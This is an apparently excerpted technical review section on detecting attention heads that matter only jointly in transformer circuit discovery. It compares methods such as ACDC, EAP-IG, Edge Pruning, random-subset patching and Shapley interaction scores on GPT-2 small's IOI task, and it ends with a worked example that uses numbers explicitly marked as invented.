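The large gap does not show that EAP-IG missed heads because of interactions. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. EAP-IG ranks each edge independently, so the highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working circuit. A single missing link can make many correctly chosen heads useless, as Hanna and colleagues found with EAP on subject–verb agreement. Errors in the gradients could also have given important edges low scores.

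The comparison also favoured ACDC. ACDC's search measured the effect of each removal using the same kind of corrupted values as the final test. The researchers chose ACDC's threshold for each model from settings that gave small circuits with good performance, then made EAP-IG's circuits the same size.

A third set of circuits, made by ranking edges by their exact patching effects and keeping the same number, could help separate these explanations because it would have no gradient error. If these circuits performed well, that would suggest the gradients were the main problem. If they also failed, a researcher could add the edges needed to connect them. Any remaining gap would be better evidence that scoring edges one at a time misses important combinations, though many small effects could also cause it.

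### How the method of disabling components changes the score

The choice of replacement values affects the scores of both automatically found circuits and the manual IOI circuit. Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. As replacements, they used average values, values from three-name prompts, and constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the model's. The full model again has a score of 1.

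| Circuit | Size | Average values | Three-name prompts | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Of the four circuits, Edge Pruning's is the furthest from the full model with average values but the closest with values from three-name prompts, where the manual circuit is the furthest. The ranking can therefore change even when the circuits stay the same. A score above 1 means the circuit prefers the correct name more strongly than the model does, which can happen if it leaves out heads that lower the logit difference. A circuit can also score near 1 when it leaves out both a helpful head and a harmful one.

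Researchers must also decide whether to disable individual edges or whole components. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that ACDC selected under all of their conditions, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the five models. Accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second test lets information travel along edges that the search discarded, so it can make an incomplete circuit look faithful.

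### Errors that the circuit does not reproduce

An average over prompts can also hide heads that matter only when the model makes a mistake. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 IOI test prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated, so these errors have little effect on average performance. They therefore measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

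With average values as replacements, the four circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The manual circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors despite its faithfulness score of 0.956. Because there are only two names to choose from, it gave the right answer on most of the prompts the model got wrong, so it does not explain why the model sometimes fails.

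The rarity of errors explains only part of this gap. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, the circuits reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The model's errors may also be close calls that a small change can reverse. Comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close narrowed the gap on several multiple-choice tasks from MIB, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit. Not all circuits had this problem. On Docstring with average values, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

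Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts of the manual IOI circuit by restoring heads at particular token positions. They chose additions that helped the circuit reproduce the model's errors without losing many correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, 63 additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a matching structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name, until it agreed with the model on correct answers as often as the expanded circuit did, reproduced 20.4%.

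Many of the restored heads affected the answer through heads already in the circuit. With the restored heads, the circuit reproduced 137 more errors. In 120 of these cases, changing the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the queries of the name movers was enough to reproduce the error. Part of that signal depended on the object in the sentence. Replacing information about the original object, such as "bone", with information about "snack" restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. Holding the S-inhibition outputs fixed eliminated 68 of those corrections.

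Five heads in the first layer instead changed how the model represented the correct name, and therefore the keys that the name movers used to find it. Changing these keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Two of the five, heads 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the manual circuit, but only at the position of the repeated name. A list of heads can therefore look complete even when the circuit omits some of what those heads do.

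These results show that the manual circuit lacks components that influence the model's choices, and that some of them work through other heads. Patching one head at a time might still find these components, because the 75.1% figure is for all 63 additions together, and some additions may individually have a clear effect on the prompts where the model makes mistakes.

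## Tests that change several heads at once

The most direct way to find heads that matter only jointly is to disable every combination of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and 32,491 edges, which form about 528 million pairs. At 100 runs per second, testing one prompt would take under two minutes for all pairs of heads, 81 minutes for all triples and 61 days for all pairs of edges. A reliable average needs many prompts, which multiplies these times.

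Testing all pairs of heads is therefore feasible in a small model, and it is enough to reveal an OR pair or a two-of-three gate, because disabling two heads breaks either one. Testing all larger groups is infeasible. The three name movers and eight backup name movers of the IOI circuit are one of about $9 \times 10^{15}$ possible sets of 11 heads. Researchers have to search only some of the combinations or find a sign of joint effects that takes less compute to measure.

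### Knockouts combined with restorations

Chen and colleagues run the same search twice. The first search starts from the clean run and tests edges by knocking them out. The second starts from the corrupted run and tests edges by restoring them. Comparing the two circuits then gives each edge a label:

- AND, if only the knockout search keeps the edge.
- OR, if only the restoration search keeps it.
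- ADDER, if both searches keep it.

Running both searches takes about twice as much compute as running one, however many edges the model has. Adding the two effects of each edge gives one combined circuit. ACDC then keeps an edge if the sum of its two increases in KL divergence reaches the threshold. For EAP, the gradient on the corrupted prompt is added to the gradient on the clean one.

The restoration search measures KL divergence from the corrupted output, so both searches start at zero divergence. Two heads with small additive effects then get similar scores in each. When both tests measure divergence from the clean run, as in the earlier example, the same heads can look like partial substitutes.

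The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the knockout circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the restoration circuit leaves out, and the comparison mislabels them as AND. Chen and colleagues compared a knockout circuit of 100 edges with restoration circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Mislabelling was acceptably low when the sizes were about equal, so they match the sizes in their experiments.

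Matching the circuits' sizes makes the method find as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model does. This is because two circuits with the same number of edges must each contain the same number of edges that the other lacks. With ACDC, Chen and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of all three edge types, which they attribute to its greedy search, but at least the match between AND and OR could come from the matched sizes.

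One check of the AND, OR and ADDER labels on the IOI task was to remove either one or two edges of the same type from the same receiver, with 30 repeats per receiver. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge did little. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. All three patterns fit the definitions, but the measure of damage was KL divergence, which quadruples when a small additive effect doubles. A large increase from one edge to two is therefore not enough to distinguish an ADDER gate from a partial OR gate.

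### What the combined circuits add

Chen and colleagues then tested completeness by removing whole circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges from GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a knockout circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, which in theory finds no OR edges from knockouts.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as the knockout circuits when the search used ACDC or Edge Pruning, and more faithful when it used EAP. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the similar faithfulness makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better.

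They also extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair. The combined circuits varied less for every task, method and size. The table shows how much the average number of differing edges fell on IOI.

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

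These results support the idea that OR gates cause some of the variation between runs. They do not show how much, because Chen and colleagues report only the reductions, not the remaining variation. For ACDC at 1,000 edges, the reduction equals about 2% of the circuit.

In the labelled IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads read from several induction heads through OR gates, while the output reads from the three name movers through an ADDER gate. Other heads compensate when a name mover is missing, but patching the edge from a name mover to the output doesn't trigger them. The patch changes only what the output receives directly from that name mover, and the backup heads still receive its normal signal. A gate label for one receiver can therefore omit substitution that takes place through another head.

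### Two tests and a two-of-three gate

Adding restorations to a method that scores heads individually does not reveal a two-of-three gate, because every head scores zero both when it is corrupted and when it is restored. The combined version of EAP also misses this gate, because it takes gradients only on the clean and corrupted prompts, where they are zero.

ACDC does better and finds two of the three heads in each direction, but the labels then depend on the order of the tests:

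| Order of knockouts | Order of restorations | Knockouts keep | Restorations keep | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | B, C | B, C | B and C: ADDER; A missing |
| A, B, C | C, B, A | B, C | A, B | A: OR; B: ADDER; C: AND |

In the second row, the two searches together find all three heads but label each one differently, although the heads have identical roles. Running the searches in opposite orders can find more heads with little extra compute, but a researcher would need further tests to find out how the heads are related.

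### Random subsets

Kramár and colleagues describe a method that patches many components in the same run. In each run, the method patches each component independently with probability $p$ and measures the total effect. A component's score is the average effect of the runs that patched it minus the average effect of those that did not. The same runs give scores for all components, and each run can use a different pair of prompts.

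The method assumes that effects approximately add up. Kramár and colleagues work out what happens if pairs of components interact. Let $I(n)$ be the knockout effect of component $n$ alone, and $\sigma_{nn'}$ the amount by which the joint effect of $n$ and $n'$ exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The expected score is then

$$I(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'} .$$

The second term is a bias when the goal is to estimate $I(n)$, but it is the quantity of interest in a search for heads that matter only jointly. Knocking out either head of an OR pair alone has no effect, yet each head gets a score of $p$ because the run also disables the other head with probability $p$.

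For interactions of any order, the expected score is the earlier curve $g_i(t)$ at $t = 1 - p$. The table gives the expected scores for each gate. The $p = 0$ column contains the ordinary knockout scores, which the expected scores approach as $p$ gets smaller.

| The behaviour needs | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both heads (AND) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| either head (OR) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
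| any two of three | 0 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| A, and either B or C | A: 1; B and C: 0 | A: 0.99; B and C: 0.09 | A: 0.75; B and C: 0.25 |

Patching each head with a higher probability $p$ makes joint effects easier to detect. But patching half of all heads may damage a real model so badly that we learn little about how it normally works. When $p$ is low, larger groups of substitutes are almost impossible to detect. A head with eight perfect substitutes has an effect only if all eight are disabled, which happens in 1 run in 256 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1 in 100 million when $p$ is 0.1.

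A low $p$ also requires more runs. Suppose an OR pair has a joint effect of 1 logit, and the total effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 logit. With $p = 0.1$, 25,000 runs give each head an expected score of 0.1 and a standard error of about 0.02. With $p = 0.5$, 400 runs give an expected score of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.1. In both cases, the expected score is about five standard errors above zero.

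### A bound on missed components

Kramár and colleagues use the same sampling to check what AtP\*, their improved gradient method, might have missed. They set aside its highest-ranked components, 1,024 in their example, and estimate an upper limit on the effects of the others. For each of these others, they run a statistical test of whether the samples rule out an effect of size $\theta$ or larger. The limit is the smallest $\theta$ they can rule out for all of them at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

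This is a useful check for gradient errors because it doesn't rely on gradients, but it only puts an upper limit on the effect of patching each component alone. A perfect backup has zero effect when patched alone, so it falls within even the tightest limit. Interactions can also distort the limit by biasing the estimates used to calculate it. A member of an OR pair may score high enough to be noticed, while a member of an AND pair scores lower than its real knockout effect.

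Kramár and colleagues also tried patching fixed blocks of components, then testing the members of the most important blocks one at a time. If both heads of an OR pair are in the same block, patching the block reveals their joint effect, but the individual tests that follow show no effect from either head. If a researcher randomly divides 144 heads into blocks of 12, two particular heads have a 1 in 13 chance of sharing a block.

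### Shapley values and pair scores

Sampling can also estimate Shapley values. A researcher draws a new $p$ between 0 and 1 for each run, instead of fixing it, and averages a head's effect over these values. A Shapley value does not show which other heads a head interacts with, so researchers usually score pairs of heads next.

A pair's score depends on which other heads are working, so averaging over those states can hide the interaction. Aghilar and colleagues illustrate this with a three-way XOR function, which takes three random binary inputs and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Their predictor computes the function perfectly, and they replace each missing input with a random bit.

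Knowing one or two of the inputs gives no information about the answer, because the remaining input is equally likely to flip it. The expected squared error is therefore ½ until all three inputs are present, when it falls to 0. If performance is the negative of the error, the only interaction term is $m(\{1,2,3\}) = ½$. Aghilar and colleagues prove that common pair scores handle this term in one of two ways:

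- Some, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, keep interactions of different sizes separate and give every pair a score of 0.
- Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, distribute the three-way term among the pairs, which get scores of magnitude ¼ even though no pair has an effect without the third input.

Their own method gives each input a synergistic part of ½ and no unique or redundant part. They stress that the theorem applies to this example and does not prove that scalar pair scores always fail.

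XOR is easier for circuit discovery than the theorem might suggest. It has the same performance function as a three-input AND gate with a total effect of ½, so ordinary knockouts find all three inputs.

The two-of-three gate is harder to detect. Each pair has an interaction of 1 when the third head is off, because both heads are needed, and −1 when it is on, because either is enough. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to 0 for every pair. The knockout and restoration scores are also 0, so a researcher could run all three tests without noticing these heads. Aghilar and colleagues' scores record the largest positive and negative interactions separately, so each pair gets a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1.

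Most of the computation comes from the number of states. Each pair score needs four measurements, and the other 142 heads of GPT-2 small can be in $2^{142}$ states. For larger sets, Aghilar and colleagues sample the states and use the same replacement values for all four measurements, so variation that affects all four tends to cancel out.

They also give a formula for the number of samples. With $V$ combinations and a loss whose values span a range of $B$, every average is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ if each average uses

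$$K \geq \frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2V}{\alpha}$$

samples. For the 1,024 combinations of ten heads, a range of 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives about 530 samples per combination. A pair score combines four averages, so it could still be off by 0.4. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors should be smaller. But the formula covers only the combinations in the sample, and a strong interaction can occur in a combination that the sample leaves out.

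### Learned masks

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjust all edges together instead of scoring them one at a time. Each edge has a mask $a$ between 0 and 1. The receiver gets a blend of the sender's clean output $z_u$ and corrupted output $z'_u$:

$$a\,z_u + (1 - a)\,z'_u .$$

Training adjusts the masks, with the model's weights fixed, to reduce the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, while a penalty pushes the proportion of removed edges towards a target. After training, edges with masks above a cut-off, such as 0.5, form the circuit. The method also uses a second set of masks, which can remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once, because very sparse circuits were hard to produce with edge masks alone.

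The gradient for each mask depends on the current values of all the other masks. If training has partly closed one input of an OR gate, the other input becomes more important and its gradient grows. Unlike EAP, the method can therefore find one member of an OR pair. By the same reasoning, it should find two members of a two-of-three gate.

On IOI sentences from many templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. They also recovered the known circuits of two Tracr models perfectly. In CodeLlama-13B, they found circuits that matched the model's performance with 0.04% of its 3.88 million edges. The method's main drawback is memory use, because it has to keep the outputs of earlier components separate so that each receiver can use a different mix of them.

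A smaller circuit counts as a better result in these tests, which works against finding substitutes. Suppose an OR pair has masks $a_1$ and $a_2$, and every open mask costs $\lambda$. Using the smooth OR formula from the earlier example, the quantity to minimise is

$$(1 - a_1)(1 - a_2) + \lambda(a_1 + a_2).$$

The first term is the lost performance and the second is the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is 1 if both masks are closed, 0.2 if both are open and 0.1 if one is open, so keeping one head is best. A smaller penalty does not change this, since two open masks give a higher total than one for any positive $\lambda$.

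Training could hold both masks at 0.9, where the pressures to open and close them balance, but this balance is unstable. If one mask rises slightly above 0.9, the other becomes less useful and begins to close. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with a toy OR gate, the initial mask values determined which input remained.

The penalty can also remove heads that contribute separately. In the earlier example of ten identical heads, removing $k$ of them gives a divergence of $0.001\,k^2$. If the penalty adds 0.01 for each head kept, the objective is lowest when five heads are removed, and any five give the same value.

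One remedy is to train a second set of masks on restorations. Chen and colleagues state in Corollary 2 that the smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains all the edges of OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate. The knockout masks supply the missing AND edges. They train the two sets of masks separately and average them, because optimising both objectives at once can make the gradients interfere.

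### Greedy and stochastic searches

A search can also build a group by disabling one head, then repeatedly adding the head that does the most further damage when disabled. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used this approach on five language models that had to copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. At each step, the search kept the selected heads disabled and tested every remaining candidate. It stopped after ten heads or when the next head added less than 5% of the damage done by the first.

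This search can find an imperfect backup. In the example of the 70% backup, it selects the primary head first, and disabling the backup then lowers performance by another 0.7.

Kadir and colleagues compared the greedy groups with 20 heads that they had selected in each model using individual tests. Only 12–20% of the combined heads appeared in both selections, but changing the greedy groups did about as much damage. They conclude that the evidence for causally important heads does not depend on one search method. The low overlap could reflect substitution between heads, but the selection criteria also differed. The individual selection required a head to affect the retrieval task more than several control tasks, while the greedy search did not.

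Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, search for groups of redundant heads. When a whole group is disabled, restoring any $K$ of its heads must recover a given share of the lost performance. The model must also do poorly without the group. Otherwise any set of exactly $K$ heads would qualify, because restoring all $K$ gives back the full model.

The definition fits heads that can replace one another, such as those in an OR pair ($K = 1$) or a two-of-three gate ($K = 2$). It does not fit a group that needs A and either B or C, because restoring B and C without A has no effect.

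Their search first disables all heads in each window of five neighbouring layers and keeps the layers that matter most. It then starts from a model without the heads in these layers and restores random subsets of them. If the worst of ten subsets performs below the threshold, the search discards the heads in that subset. Otherwise it tries smaller subsets, down to a size of ten. Sampling makes the search feasible, but it can discard useful heads. A subset with only one head of an AND pair may perform poorly because the other is missing, and the search then discards the one that is present.

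Chowdhary and colleagues applied the method to grammar and arithmetic tasks in Gemma-9B. They measured performance as the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the model's final-layer activations to separate correct from incorrect examples. Disabling the critical layers reduced this accuracy from 0.99 to 0.55 on arithmetic statements, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The selected heads varied somewhat over 20 trials, which the researchers interpret as a sign that several groups of heads may perform the same function. Some of the variation could also be noise, since the search is random and uses small batches of examples.

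Another way to propose groups is to cluster heads that are active on the same inputs, then disable each cluster. This works best for substitutes that are already active in the intact model, and it can miss a backup that responds only after another head is disabled. A large effect doesn't show that every head in the cluster matters, because an OR pair clustered with ten irrelevant heads has the same joint effect as the pair alone. Researchers can find the relevant heads by disabling the whole cluster and then restoring different heads.

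### Why single-head screening can defeat the search

Researchers often screen heads individually to reduce the compute a joint search needs. Kadir and colleagues searched only the 30 heads with the largest individual effects, in models with 128 to 1,152 candidate heads. A perfect backup has an individual effect of zero, so this screen would usually exclude it. The greedy search could have revealed the backup after disabling the primary head, but only if the backup had passed the screen.

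Hybrid methods that run EAP before ACDC have the same weakness, because ACDC then tests only the edges that EAP kept. Training masks on the kept edges would not recover the dropped ones either.

For heads, the savings from screening may not justify the risk. Selecting ten heads from a list of 30 takes at most 255 tests after the initial screen. Without the screen, selecting ten from the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes at most 1,395. Even with 1,152 heads, selecting ten takes at most 11,475 tests, about a third of the number in one ACDC pass over the edges of GPT-2 small.

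An unscreened greedy search still needs a first head with a visible effect. If the only relevant heads form a perfect OR pair or a two-of-three gate, changing any single head in the first step has no effect. The search could instead start by testing all pairs, or choose its starting heads using scores from random subsets or EAP-IG.

### A worked check of one group

Suppose a researcher suspects that heads A, B and C, all in the same layer, work together on the IOI task. The following procedure tests that idea:

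1. Choose the metric and replacement values in advance, and use new prompts that played no part in selecting the group. Otherwise chance can produce a convincing result. If none of the 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small interacted, the largest estimate would still be almost four standard errors above zero.
2. Run every prompt with all combinations of the three heads on and off. This takes eight runs per prompt.
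3. Compare each head's effect in the different states, using the same prompts throughout.
4. Repeat the measurements with randomly chosen groups of three heads from the same layer.
5. Disable the whole group and test each remaining head for a larger effect than it has in the intact model.

Suppose step 2 gives these average logit differences (invented numbers):

| Working heads | Logit difference |
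|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3.5 |
| A, B | 3.5 |
| A, C | 3.4 |
| B, C | 3.4 |
| A | 2.1 |
| B | 2.2 |
| C | 2.0 |
| none | 2.0 |

Disabling heads A, B and C together lowers the logit difference by 1.5, but their individual scores are small. The knockout scores are 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, and the restoration scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0. Head C therefore appears irrelevant in both tests, and A and B appear to matter very little.

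The intermediate states show that C belongs to the group. Disabling C lowers the logit difference from 3.4 to 2.2 when A is already off, and from 3.4 to 2.1 when B is already off. Any two of the heads produce almost the full effect, while one alone produces little of it.

The researcher also needs to check that the interaction is larger than the noise. Disabling A and C together lowers the metric by 1.3 logits, while their separate effects add up to 0.1, so the excess is 1.2. The excess is calculated from four averages. If each had an independent standard error of 0.1, the excess would have a standard error of 0.2. Using the same prompts for all four averages usually reduces this error. The random groups in step 4 show how often excesses this large occur among heads the researcher had no reason to suspect.

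Even with all three heads disabled, the model prefers the right name by 2.0 logits, so other heads must contribute to the answer. Step 5 tests each of the remaining 141 heads once in the intact model and once with the group disabled. Together with the eight runs from step 2, this takes 290 runs per prompt, compared with more than 32,000 for ACDC. If the knockout effect of another head, D, rises from 0 in the intact model to 0.6 logits with the group disabled, D may be a backup. The researcher can then add D to the group and measure all 16 combinations on new prompts, using corrupted values to disable the heads. Repeating the measurements with averages checks that the interaction does not depend on how the heads are disabled.
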